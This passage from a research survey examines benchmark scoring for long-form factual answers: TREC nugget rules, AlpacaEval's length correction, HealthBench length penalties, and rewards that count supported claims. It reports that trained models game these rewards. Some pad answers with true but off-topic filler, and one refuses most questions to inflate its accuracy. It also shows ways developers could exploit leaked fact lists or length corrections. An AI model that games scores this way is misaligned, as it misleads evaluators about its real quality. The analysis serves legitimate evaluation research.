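A system that knows the expected facts can include them in its answers without being any better at answering questions in general. Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Insider Knowledge* with a program that writes reports from retrieved documents. They used 19 report requests from TREC, for which people had written lists of 10 to 20 facts without help from a language model.

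Giving the program the lists of expected facts raised its recall by 44 to 59 per cent. When it could also use the judge's prompts to filter its sentences, it scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on every measure, including recall and the share of citations that supported their sentences. The researchers then compared two reports on lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, one from the ordinary program and one from the version with inside knowledge, and could not agree on which contained more relevant facts.

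A system can get some of this advantage without a leak. The ordinary program plans its reports around its own list of likely questions, and for the Roundup report it correctly predicted that the official list would include a question about how much a court had ordered the manufacturer, Bayer, to pay Dewayne Johnson. Such predictions should be easier when a language model has also drafted the official list.

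Dietz and colleagues recommend blind evaluation, in which developers submit their systems without seeing the lists or the judge's prompts. This can protect a benchmark from deliberate tuning, but it does not prevent the unplanned drift, described earlier, that can occur when a list is used as a training reward.

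## The case for correcting scores for length

A list of expected facts stops filler from raising recall, but it does not stop a system from writing too much. When training rewarded only rubric coverage, answers grew to about 9,000 characters. Another approach is to penalize length. A longer answer then scores higher only if the extra text raises the score by more than the penalty lowers it, so there is no set number of facts to aim at.

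### An allowance for each fact found

TREC penalized length in this way in 2003, when it introduced definition questions such as "Who is Vlad the Impaler?" It did so again in 2004, when each series of questions about a subject ended with a request for anything else of interest. An assessor read all the systems' answers, listed the "nuggets" of information worth having, and marked some as vital. A good answer had to include the vital nuggets and could include the others.

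Voorhees, in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*, gives the scoring rules:

- Recall (R): the share of the vital nuggets that the answer contains
- Allowance: 100 characters, not counting spaces, for each nugget in the answer, vital or not
- Precision (P): 1 if the answer fits within its allowance, and otherwise 1 − (length − allowance)/length, which equals allowance/length
- Score: 10PR/(9P + R), an F-score that treats recall as three times as important as precision

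TREC used length as a substitute for true precision, which requires counting every claim in an answer. Assessors in an early trial found such counting unworkable, but claim extractors now do it.

*Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, by Voorhees, describes the pilot study for these questions, which used the same rules but gave recall a weight of five. For the question "Who is Christopher Reeve?", the assessor listed six nuggets, three of them vital: his acting, his accident, and his treatment. One system's answer contained the first two and mentioned his campaigning. Its recall was therefore 2/3 and its allowance 300 characters. The answer used only about 170, so its precision was 1 and its score 0.675.

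Adding the missing nugget in 100 characters would raise the score to 1, while adding 300 characters of irrelevant text instead would lower it to 0.666.

Because the allowance grows with the useful content, no single length is best. An answer with three nuggets can run to 300 characters without penalty, and an answer with twelve can run to 1,200. If a developer told a system to always write 1,200 characters, its precision would fall to 0.25 on any question for which it found only three nuggets. This also removes the earlier problem of the obscure person with ten facts on record, since a short list of facts leads to a short answer.

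The rules still left room for guessing. The answer about Reeve had 130 characters to spare, which the system could have filled with guesses without lowering its score. Even beyond the allowance, a wrong guess lowered the score only slightly because recall was weighted so heavily. Suppose a list has ten nuggets, all vital, and an answer of 1,000 characters contains six of them and so scores 0.6. A further guess of 100 characters raises the expected score if its chance of matching a missing nugget exceeds 6 per cent with the 2004 weight, or 2.3 per cent with the pilot's. If recall and precision counted equally, the guess would need a 30 per cent chance.

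### How closely length tracked human judgement

Voorhees calls length a crude approximation to precision, but found that scores based on it agreed well with people's opinions of the answers. The pilot compared eight sets of answers, A to H, to the same 25 questions. Two assessors first marked each answer for content and organisation without using a list of nuggets. They liked F best and A second, and C and H least. The scores calculated from nuggets and length put the same sets at the top and bottom. The ranking was the same with either assessor's nugget judgements, except for D and G, whose scores were nearly equal.

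The agreement depended on giving length little weight. F's answers averaged 936 characters and G's 165. When Voorhees lowered the weight on recall, G rose from fourth place to first, overtaking F. B, which wrote the longest answers, fell from sixth place to last, below the two systems that the assessors had liked least. Voorhees reasonably presents such changes as a way to reflect different users' preferences, but they also mean that the pilot supports using length as a small correction to recall, not giving the two equal weight.

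Eight systems is a small sample, and scores on the full TREC task were imprecise. With 50 definition questions in 2003, two systems' scores had to differ by 0.1 before the difference was reliable at the 95 per cent level, and few pairs differed by that much.

### Estimating the result at equal length

Two decades later, benchmark designers faced the same problem in tests that had no list of nuggets. AlpacaEval gives 805 instructions to a model and to a fixed baseline model, and a language model judges which answer is better. The tested model's score is its win rate, the average probability that the judge prefers its answer. This score measures general preference, not factual accuracy, and early versions of AlpacaEval favoured long answers.

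Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. They fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a win from three terms added together:

1. The model term represents the overall quality of the tested model relative to the baseline.
2. The length term depends on the difference in length between the two answers. It flattens out for large differences, so the thousandth extra word matters less than the tenth.
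3. The instruction term allows for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others.

The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction over all instructions with the length term set to zero. To test the correction, the researchers asked models either to answer in as much detail as possible or to be as concise as possible while still giving the necessary information.

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: controlled | Normal: raw | Normal: controlled | Detailed: raw | Detailed: controlled |
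|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Preview (the baseline) | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |

One sentence in the prompt moved GPT-4 Preview's raw win rate by 41 points, and the correction cut that to 10. For the older GPT-4, the correction only narrowed the range from 13.8 points to 12.2. Relative to the size of the scores, the average variation across prompts fell from 25 to 10 per cent. Some variation should remain, because a detailed answer can also be better.

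The correction also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. The evidence for that improvement was modest (p = 0.07).

Correcting for length created a new way to cheat. A developer can cut a system's bad answers to a few characters and leave only its best ones at full length. The regression used for the correction then counts the losses as an effect of short length and predicts a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. They added a penalty that keeps the length term small, which lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

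### Later findings about the correction

The regression can estimate the effect of length only if a model has written both long and short answers. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check whether a model has done so. If a model always writes about 3,000 characters, the data cannot show how well it would have done with 1,500. The paper suggests prompting such models for answers of other lengths.

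A more basic problem is that longer answers usually contain more useful information. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) repeated the text of GPT-4's answers three times, which made them longer without adding information, and the win rate fell below 50 per cent. Asking for comprehensive answers raised it. The judge was therefore responding to more than length, and a correction that removes the whole effect of length may also remove credit for useful detail. Hu and colleagues instead propose comparing each answer with a baseline answer of similar length.

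It is unclear how much judges still favour length. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in 21 judges on one benchmark, but warns against generalising from this result. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found the bias in all five of the 2026 language-model judges it tested. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), the longer summary won about 74 per cent of decided comparisons. The summaries typically differed by only 13 or 14 words, though some of the longer ones may have been better.

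Differences between judges may explain part of the disagreement. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that three of its judges preferred expanded answers, while Claude leaned towards the shorter version and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. All the judges preferred the longer answer when the shorter one was missing real content. A correction estimated with one judge may therefore be wrong for another.

The choice of correction can also affect rankings. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) recalculated AlpacaEval results with two methods of length control. The order of some models depended on the method and the judge, but one Qwen model beat a larger one under both methods and with all three judges, despite giving longer answers.

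### A fixed price on HealthBench

OpenAI uses a simpler correction for HealthBench, its set of 5,000 health conversations, and for HealthBench Professional, which covers questions from clinicians. Longer answers have more chances to meet a rubric's criteria. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) acknowledges that a developer could raise scores by making answers longer without making them more useful or safer.

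To set the price, OpenAI ran several of its models at different verbosity settings and measured how scores changed with length. The resulting formula is:

Adjusted score = raw score − price × (length − 2,000)/500

On a scale of 0 to 100, the penalty per 500 characters is 2.99 points on HealthBench, 1.47 on HealthBench Professional, 3.92 on the harder subset HealthBench Hard, and 0.20 on another subset, HealthBench Consensus. Answers under 2,000 characters receive a bonus at the same rate.

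GPT-5.1, for example, had a raw HealthBench score of 64.2 and averaged 4,222 characters per answer. That is 2,222 characters above the reference length, or 4.44 blocks of 500. Deducting 2.99 points per block lowers the score by 13.3 points, to 50.9. The table gives the HealthBench results for all five models in the system card.

| Model | Raw score | Average length (characters) | Adjusted score |
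|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 2,904 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 4,222 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.7 | 2,645 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.7 | 2,275 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 |

The adjustment moves GPT-5.1 from first place to last. It narrows the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 only slightly, from 2.7 points to 2.5, because their answers were similar in length.

The 2,000-character reference length has no effect on HealthBench rankings. Moving it to 3,000 would add 5.98 points to every model's score and leave the gaps between them unchanged. The length correction can change rankings only through the number of points it deducts per character.

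### How a price differs from a target

Under F1@K, each true claim raises the score substantially until the answer has K of them, and hardly at all afterwards. With a constant penalty per character, adding 150 characters to a HealthBench answer lowers the score by 0.9 points, whether the answer has 1,000 characters or 5,000. At any length, adding a sentence that meets an important criterion raises the score, and adding one that meets no criterion lowers it.

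Each system still has a best length, because extra text usually brings smaller and smaller gains. The next table applies the HealthBench length penalty to two invented systems.

| Characters | System F: raw | System F: adjusted | System G: raw | System G: adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 45 | 51.0 | 45 | 51.0 |
| 2,000 | 53 | 53.0 | 54 | 54.0 |
| 3,000 | 57 | 51.0 | 62 | 56.0 |
| 4,000 | 59 | 47.0 | 66 | 54.0 |

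Of these lengths, F scores best at 2,000 characters and G, which has more useful facts to include, at 3,000. A length penalty does not rule out tuning, since a developer could find the best length by experiment and tell the system to use it. But the developer cannot get that length directly from the formula, as they can get a target number of facts from K, and a system that learns more useful facts can raise its score by writing more.

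Guessing can also still raise the expected score. If a criterion is worth 10 points out of 100, adding a 150-character sentence raises the expected score as long as the sentence has more than a 9 per cent chance of meeting the criterion. To discourage such guesses, the rubric also has to deduct points for errors.

A length penalty works against filler only when filler earns no credit, as under TREC's nugget scoring or a rubric. Suppose a benchmark instead gave one point for every supported claim and deducted half a point per 100 characters. A supported filler claim of 50 characters would still gain 0.75 points. Raising the penalty to two points per 100 characters would remove that gain, but it would also remove the gain from a useful claim of the same length.

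### When the price is wrong

OpenAI estimated its length penalties from its own models. Another developer's models may gain more from extra length and can then still raise their scores by writing more, or they may gain less and score higher by writing little. Newer models may also use extra space better than the models used to estimate the penalties.

A moderate error in the length penalty can change a ranking. GPT-5.1's raw HealthBench score was 5.8 points higher than GPT-5.5's, and its answers were 1,909 characters longer. GPT-5.1 therefore stays ahead only if the penalty is below 1.52 points per 500 characters. The HealthBench penalty of 2.99 puts it well behind, but the HealthBench Professional penalty of 1.47 would have kept it narrowly ahead. The right penalty depends on both the questions and the models, so evaluators need to estimate it again when either changes. Publishing the raw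 score and length, as OpenAI does, lets readers try other penalties.

One weakness of AlpacaEval's regression is that it relies on whatever variation in length a model happens to show. Setting the length correction by experiment avoids this, because running the same models at several verbosity settings produces both long and short answers.

### Characters are not facts

Two answers of equal length can contain very different amounts of information. One might list six drug interactions in the space that another uses to explain a single one, and a patient may need the explanation. A length penalty also applies to words that make a claim more accurate, such as "in adults" or "according to one small trial". A system that learns to write shorter answers could drop these qualifications, and its score would rise unless the rubric required them.

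Evaluators could instead penalize each claim, as Liu and Wang's training reward does. The penalty would then depend on how the extractor splits sentences, whereas anyone can count characters and get the same result. Character counts are harder to compare across languages, though, because the same facts take far fewer characters in Chinese than in English.

### What short answers leave out

The HealthBench bonus can make up for missing content, so two models can get the same score even when one leaves out information that a reader needs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports a raw score of 47.9 for GPT-5.3 Instant, whose answers average 1,724 characters, and 50.8 for GPT-5.1 Instant, whose answers average 2,208. After the adjustment, both have 49.6. LLM Reference's *HealthBench* page shows the same effect for two variants in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 preview. One scored 55.6 with answers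 of 1,764 characters and the other 58.7 with 2,285, and both became 57.0 after the adjustment.

Taken literally, the formula would give even an empty answer 12 points on HealthBench for being 2,000 characters short. TREC's rules had no such bonus, since precision could not exceed 1 and an answer without vital nuggets scored zero. OpenAI could stop rewarding answers for being shorter than 2,000 characters, but then there would be no penalty for adding text up to that length, and models could gain by aiming for it.

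Results for newer models show why completeness needs a separate score. *InclusionMed* (Nie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on HealthBench Professional. GPT-6 Astra had the higher length-adjusted score in 9 of 14 body-system categories. Without the adjustment, it met 73.9 per cent of the completeness criteria, weighted by importance, and Claude met 84.2 per cent. Claude led by a similar margin on criteria for actionable advice, while GPT-6 Astra did better on communication and on asking for missing information. These pass rates don't show how much of the difference comes from length, but a clinician choosing between the two models would want to see them as well as the adjusted scores.

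## Whether trained systems exploit fact counts

Critics of F1@K predict that a system trained on a count of supported claims will learn to add claims that don't help the reader. Some evidence on this comes from several research groups that trained models on factuality rewards and then checked the answers in other ways. They mostly used small open models, and none varied the target K alone.

### A reward with three terms

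The most informative experiment is in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. The researchers, most of them at Meta, trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. They first gave it examples of reasoning through a factual question before answering, then trained it with a form of GRPO on about 4,000 further questions. The model wrote four answers to each question, and a fast version of VeriScore counted the claims. For an answer with S supported claims out of T, the reward is:

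S/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μW

- S/(T + 1) is precision, with 1 added to avoid dividing by zero.
- log(1 + S) is the uncapped reward for detail mentioned earlier.
- W rewards relevance and general quality. It is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise.

The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance matter, and an answer in the wrong format gets −1. Amatya and colleagues call this method FactGRPO.

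The researchers added the relevance term after seeing answers like the earlier one about Leon Wildes. The model filled that answer with correct facts about immigration law after a statement that details of his work were not readily available. These facts scored well on both precision and detail.

The researchers trained the model with different combinations of terms to see what each one did. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's. The last column is a rough F1 calculated from the averages.

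| Terms in the reward | Precision (%) | Supported | Unsupported | Win rate (%) | Rough F1@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 | 0.56 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 | 0.80 |
| Precision, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 | 0.85 |
| Precision, relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 | 0.78 |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 | 0.80 |
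| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 | 0.80 |

The version trained on precision plus detail had the highest precision of any version and made 63 per cent more supported claims than the starting model, yet it had the lowest win rate when GPT-4o judged the answers. The researchers found that it had added general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. F1@32 would have ranked this version first and the version with the best win rate last among the trained models. With a target of 64, the version with all three terms and the larger detail weight would have come first, with a score of about 0.68, but its win rate was also below 50 per cent.

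The detail term probably did not cause all of this directly. At a weight of 0.01, going from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward, while the rise in precision that came with it adds about 0.05. Adding a true general statement raises the reward mainly by making errors a smaller share of the claims, as in the earlier example of a system that adds filler after reaching its target. Rewarding precision without any detail term also lowered the win rate, to 43.5 per cent. The table has only one result for each reward, so some of the difference between the two versions may be chance variation in training.

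A lower win rate also doesn't prove that filler was the reason. The researchers published no count of irrelevant claims and used no human judges, and GPT-4o may have rated the answers lower for other reasons. The stronger evidence is that adding the relevance term to precision raised the win rate by 11 points, while precision fell by 1.6 points and supported claims fell by one per answer.

### How much filler the relevance term can stop

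In these experiments μ is 0.1, so beating the starting model's answer adds 0.1 to the reward. Suppose an answer has 40 claims, 28 of them supported, and would win the comparison. Adding 10 true filler claims raises the precision term from 0.68 to 0.75. If the filler makes the answer lose, the model gains about 0.06 but loses 0.1, so padding lowers its reward. With 19 filler claims, the gain reaches 0.1 and offsets the loss. With a detail weight of 0.1, 12 filler claims are enough to offset it, which is consistent with the lower win rate in the last row of the table.

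The relevance term has no effect on an answer that would lose anyway, so it adds no penalty for changing the subject when the model can state almost no correct facts about the original one.

The paper's main version uses precision and relevance, with no detail term. Its win rate was above 50 per cent on five of the six benchmarks, but 47.1 per cent on Factory-Hard, a set of difficult questions. Precision still rose more there than on any other benchmark, from 22.2 to 54.8 per cent. This could mean that the model gave safe, general statements on the questions it was least able to answer accurately, but one benchmark is weak evidence.

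The paper prints two answers about Bellevue Hospital in New York that show both real improvement and some padding. The starting model listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as a psychiatrist who had worked there. The trained model left out this and many other doubtful details, and added the hospital's address. But after describing Bellevue's emergency department as one of the busiest in the city, it also wrote that the hospital is "equipped to handle emergency situations".

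The gains in precision are unlikely to come from quirks of one checker, because training used Llama 3.3 70B to extract and verify claims, while the final evaluation used VeriScore's original extractor and verifier. But both checkers give credit for filler.

### Other rewards

The same paper also reports results for a version trained with DPO on pairs of answers of similar length. Average precision rose to 67.8 per cent and supported claims to 25.7, but the win rate fell to 37.8 per cent. Matching the lengths stopped the model from writing less but did nothing to keep its claims useful.

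In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) report a similar loss of general quality. They trained two small Qwen3 models and compared several rewards. With VeriScore as the reward, the smaller model's share of incorrect claims fell by 29 per cent. However, training on continuous factuality scores of this kind lowered results on AlpacaEval, the test of general answer quality, by 22.8 per cent.

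Chen and colleagues give an answer a reward of 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between it and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise, so adding true claims does not raise the reward. Training with this reward cut the smaller model's share of incorrect claims by 43 per cent, while the AlpacaEval result fell by only 1.4 per cent. They report that the trained models kept nearly the same number of correct claims and dropped many of the false ones. In principle, a model could earn the full reward by saying almost nothing, but the training also penalizes it for moving far from its original behaviour.

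Unlike VeriScore, the two-valued reward doesn't split the answer into claims, and it penalizes contradictions instead of missing support. Because the two rewards differ in several ways, the AlpacaEval result shows that training on a claim-based score can make answers worse, but not that counting claims was the cause.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* has the strongest evidence on the other side. Two of its baselines were trained from the same 14-billion-parameter model, one on FActScore alone and the other on FActScore plus the number of claims. GPT-4.1 compared the answers of both with those of the original model.

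| Reward | Precision (%) | Recall at 64 (%) | F1@64 | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 76.0 | 40.3 | 0.507 | – |
| FActScore | 78.0 | 40.6 | 0.504 | 29.6 |
| FActScore and number of claims | 75.7 | 65.2 | 0.685 | 70.3 |

On LongFact, rewarding the number of claims lowered precision by 2.3 points compared with rewarding FActScore alone, but the win rate more than doubled. The win rate also doubled on Factory-Hard, from 30.2 to 61.5 per cent. This suggests that rewarding the number of claims does not always lead to padding that readers dislike.

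The choice of judge may explain part of the conflict. GPT-4.1 was told to rank the answers by factuality and comprehensiveness, so extra facts counted in an answer's favour. In the experiment with three terms, GPT-4o used a prompt about following instructions. The trained models also had different starting points, and one that had been giving too little detail could genuinely improve by giving more. Nobody has had people read both sets of answers, which would be the obvious way to settle the question.

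### Five methods on one model

Published gains are hard to compare because each team uses its own model, questions and checker. Amatya and colleagues removed these differences by training Llama 3.1 8B with five methods and testing every version the same way. They trained adapters, which are small sets of added weights, and left the original weights unchanged. The tests included 495 biographies and 253 general factual requests, both scored with VeriScore, and two sets of short questions.

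The next table gives the results for biographies, averaged over the 490 prompts that allow all versions to be compared.

| Method | What the training favours | Claims | Supported | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1 |
| FLAME | High precision on factual questions | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8 |
| FactAlign | High F1@100 and accurate sentences | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3 |
| KnowRL | Correct short answers, or admitting ignorance | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1 |
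| FactGRPO | Precision and relevance | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2 |
| FAITH | Short answers suited to what the model knows | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4 |

None of the methods improved substantially on the untrained model. FactGRPO had the highest F1@20 for biographies, 0.383 compared with 0.370 without training, but the difference was not statistically significant. After Amatya and colleagues removed claims that a language model judged irrelevant, FactGRPO's advantage over the untrained model grew to 0.017 and became significant, though it was still much smaller than the published improvement.

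FAITH had the highest precision because its answers were extremely short. Its biographies averaged three words, compared with 274 from the untrained model, and contained an average of 0.4 supported claims. F1@20 correctly gave FAITH a low score, about 0.04. The short answers seem to result from the first stage of training, in which the model imitated short reference answers, rather than from optimizing the reward. Answers were already three words long after that first stage, and the reward stage didn't change their length.

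KnowRL is a clearer example of a score that rises while performance gets worse, although the questions were short. Its published accuracy figure excludes refusals. When Amatya and colleagues asked the released KnowRL model 500 questions, it refused 93 per cent of them. Correct answers fell from nine to two, but accuracy rose from 2.0 to 5.7 per cent because the model attempted only 35 questions.

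KnowRL's correctness term gives 2 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal. If p is the chance of being right, an attempt scores 3p − 1 on average, so refusing scores higher whenever p is below two thirds. Models from several training runs with other settings refused almost every time. The model trained with the full published recipe refused only 0.2 per cent of the time, which shows that an incentive in the formula doesn't always determine what a model learns.

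### Filler in the biographies

At least one filler claim appeared in 36 per cent of FactGRPO's biographies. The most striking examples come from a first training run that mistakenly left out the relevance term. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it wasn't sure it had any information about him. It then explained that garden designers consider climate, soil type and the desired look, and named several well-known designers, including Gertrude Jekyll. VeriScore accepted nearly all of this, and the precision term was 0.93.

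An answer that admitted ignorance and made no checkable claims would have scored 0. A real attempt at a biography, with average precision, would have scored about a third. With the relevance term restored, winning the comparison could have added only 0.1 to the biography's score, so the essay on garden design would still have scored more than twice as much.

When asked about other little-known people, the model also switched to subjects it could describe more accurately, as the early model had done with Leon Wildes. For a humorist called Shaolin, it described the Shaolin Temple in China and scored 0.84. For Rangi Te Kanawa, it gave facts about the opera singer Kiri Te Kanawa and scored 0.67.

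Amatya and colleagues also found that FactGRPO's biographies tended to earn more reward when they contained more filler claims, which they call reward hacking. The evidence clearly shows that filler raises the reward, but it is much weaker evidence that training taught the model to produce filler, for three reasons.

Filler was just as common in the other models. Among the four methods that still wrote full-length biographies, 36 to 46 per cent of the biographies contained filler, with FactGRPO the lowest. The relevance check removed 1.1 of FactGRPO's 10.1 supported claims per biography and 1.4 of the untrained model's 12.0, about the same proportion. On general factual requests, it removed 25 per cent of FactGRPO's supported claims and 20 per cent of the untrained model's. The difference might be a small effect of training, but the language model that labelled the claims also made mistakes,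 which the next section examines.

The average reward rose only from 0.704 over the first 80 training steps to 0.718 over the last 80, while individual batches varied by as much as 0.9. The model had not learned to earn more reward, so it had not learned to exploit the reward.

Amatya and colleagues also trained for only 400 steps, about a tenth of the published training, and used adapters, whereas the original researchers updated all the weights. Precision on biographies rose by 1.1 points, compared with 21 in the original paper, and the number of supported claims fell. The team had predicted such a small gain before evaluating the model, and they say the result shows the limits of a tenth of the training but doesn't establish the limits of the method.

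The wider comparison has similar limits. Amatya and colleagues trained each method once, on one model with 8 billion parameters, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs. A larger model might improve its accuracy more easily, or might find the loopholes sooner. They also retrained FLAME at its original size of 70 billion parameters. Its precision on biographies was 2.6 points higher than with ordinary training, but a judge preferred its general answers only 37.7 per cent of the time, compared with the 51.2 per cent its developers had reported. The original reward models were unavailable, so Amatya and colleagues used substitutes, which may have caused some of that difference.

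### Training on F1@100 itself

Most of these rewards don't set a target length or number of facts. FactAlign does, because it labels a whole answer as good or bad by its F1@100. It is therefore the closest available test of what F1@K does in training. Huang and Chen's printed equation counts all claims towards recall, but their published scores match the usual version, which counts only supported claims.

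They trained three models. The supported and unsupported figures below are estimates, obtained by multiplying the average number of claims by average precision.

| Model | Claims | Supported | Unsupported | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, before | 66.8 | 52 | 15 | 77.4 |
| Gemma 2B, after | 135.1 | 108 | 28 | 79.6 |
| Phi-3 Mini, before | 81.5 | 61 | 21 | 74.4 |
| Phi-3 Mini, after | 106.7 | 84 | 23 | 78.3 |
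| Llama 3 8B, before | 121.5 | 87 | 34 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, after | 132.6 | 104 | 29 | 78.5 |

Gemma improved its score mainly by writing more, as an earlier section showed. Llama 3, which already wrote long answers, made more supported claims and fewer unsupported ones. None of the three models became less precise. Their scores on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, also rose, by 1.3 points out of 10 for Gemma and by less than 0.1 for the others. If the extra claims were filler, the MT-Bench judge did not penalize the models for it, though MT-Bench uses different questions.

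Amatya and colleagues tested the released Llama 3 version again, on 190 questions, alongside the model it started from.

| Per answer | Before FactAlign | After FactAlign |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | 46.0 | 45.2 |
| Supported | 30.5 | 32.4 |
| Unsupported | 14.7 | 12.0 |
| F1@100 | 0.415 | 0.441 |

Supported claims rose by 6 per cent and unsupported claims fell by 19 per cent, while the total number of claims stayed near 46. F1@100 rose by 2.7 points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.3 to 4.2), and the gain was slightly larger when the checker used Wikipedia instead of web search. Only the comparison between the two models is informative, because these answers were much shorter than those in the original study and the new questions shifted all scores by about 19 points.

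This is improvement rather than padding, which would have raised the score more. With about 30 supported claims and a target of 100, any claim with more than a 21 per cent chance of passing raises the expected score. Adding 20 guesses, half of them right, would have raised F1@100 by about 7 points. The released model did not add such guesses, perhaps because FactAlign also labels individual sentences by accuracy. Those labels directly discourage guessing, and F1@K has no equivalent. They do not discourage true filler, but filler would have raised the total number of claims unless it had replaced claims of other kinds.

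Amatya and colleagues got a different result when they retrained Gemma 2B without the general preference data. Its answers became shorter, from 705 words to 593 on average, and denser, from 7.7 claims per 100 words to 10.0. Unsupported claims grew faster than supported ones, and F1@100 fell by 2.6 points.

The retrained model packed more claims into each sentence, as a model exploiting a fact count might, but its score fell, and exploiting a score should at least raise it. Huang and Chen had also seen a small fall when they left out the general data, and they noticed that their model overfitted and often repeated itself. In the retrained model, however, the share of answers that contained the same sentence at least three times fell from 33 to 19 per cent. The training seems to have gone wrong in a way that has little to do with the target.

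### Whether systems aim at K

No published research documents a leaderboard entry tuned to K. The closest case is the report-writing program that Dietz and colleagues fitted to a list of expected facts as an experiment. It was not one of the original submissions to the evaluation.

The lack of a known case is weak evidence that no developer aims at a fact count. A developer who wrote "give about 70 facts" into a system prompt for a test would have little reason to announce it, and outsiders could not detect it from an F1@K score alone. They would need the number of claims in each answer, and preferably the system's answers to the same questions under its ordinary settings.

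In FactAlign's results table, the further a model started below 100 supported claims, the more claims it added, and two of the three models finished just above 100, at about 108 and 104. Training towards K would produce this pattern, but so might the test questions, which asked for as much detail as possible, or the general preference data, which encourages long answers. The trained models also wrote longer biographies, with Gemma's going from 27 claims to 52, so at least part of the change was a general tendency to write more.

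Huang and Chen showed that their models respond to what the labels reward. When they labelled some answers by precision and others by recall, changing the proportions moved the trained model along a precision-recall curve. They also tried counting an answer as good if its F1@100 was above 0.65, 0.75 or 0.85, and 0.75 gave the best score, but they kept K at 100 throughout.

Critics of F1@K infer more than the experiments show. Models trained on claim-based rewards have produced off-topic facts that earned high rewards, and in one careful comparison a judge did not prefer the versions with the best factual scores. But the reward in that comparison did not include K. The claim that systems aim for K rests on the formula and on the pattern in three FactAlign models.

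The formula does make the inference plausible. For an answer with 30 supported claims out of 40, one more true filler claim raises F1@64 by 0.014, but raises the precision-plus-detail reward that produced the lowest win rate by only about 0.007. One more false claim lowers F1@64 by 0.005 and the other reward by about 0.017. As long as the answer is below the target, F1@64 rewards filler about twice as much and penalizes errors about a third as much.

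A direct test would be to train the same model three times, with the target K set to 32, 64 and 128, using the same questions and no other reward. If the number of supported claims settles near the target each time, the model is adjusting its answers to K. If all three versions give similar answers, the target matters less than its critics think.

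## Whether true but useless claims can be screened out

A fixed target of K facts would be much harder to exploit if the scorer could remove filler before counting, because a system could then reach K only by adding useful facts. A claim can be useless because it is obvious, repeats an earlier claim, or is off topic, and no single filter catches all three kinds.

### Padding on purpose

Jiang and colleagues tested how high answers made of obvious or repeated facts could score. They wrote model answers about five people by hand and had Mistral 7B imitate them for about a thousand others. Some answers contain only obvious statements, such as that the actor Song Kang has a name, knows somebody and is mortal. Others restate one easy fact. Emmett Skilton's biography states in 20 different sentences, including one about his birth certificate, that he comes from New Zealand.

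The researchers then trained Mistral 7B and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, to respond with obvious or repeated statements when asked for an ordinary biography. Mistral's normal biographies had a FActScore precision of 54.0 per cent. Obvious statements raised that to 83.0 per cent, and even GPT-2 reached 82.2 per cent with them. With repetition, Mistral reached 78.0 per cent but GPT-2 only 35.4 per cent, probably because a model has to produce a true fact before it can repeat it.

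### How Core selects claims

Their remedy, Core, works between the extraction of claims and the checking:

1. An entailment model, which judges whether one statement follows from another, compares every pair of claims.
2. Each claim gets a weight for how surprising it is, given statements that hold for almost any subject of that type.
3. A solver finds the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim follows from another. A minimum share of the set must also follow from the sentences they came from, which guards against extraction errors.
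4. The checker sees only the claims in that set.

For biographies, the background list has nine statements, such as that the person exists. A model estimates the probability of a claim given each statement, and the claim's weight is the negative logarithm of the highest probability. Core then subtracts a small amount from the weight, so if a claim follows from the list, its weight falls below zero and the claim is dropped.

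The next table shows four claims about the astronaut Michael Collins, with invented probabilities.

| Claim | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Collins is a person | 1 | 0 |
| Collins was a pilot | 0.05 | 3.0 |
| Collins was the command module pilot of Apollo 11 | 0.0001 | 9.2 |
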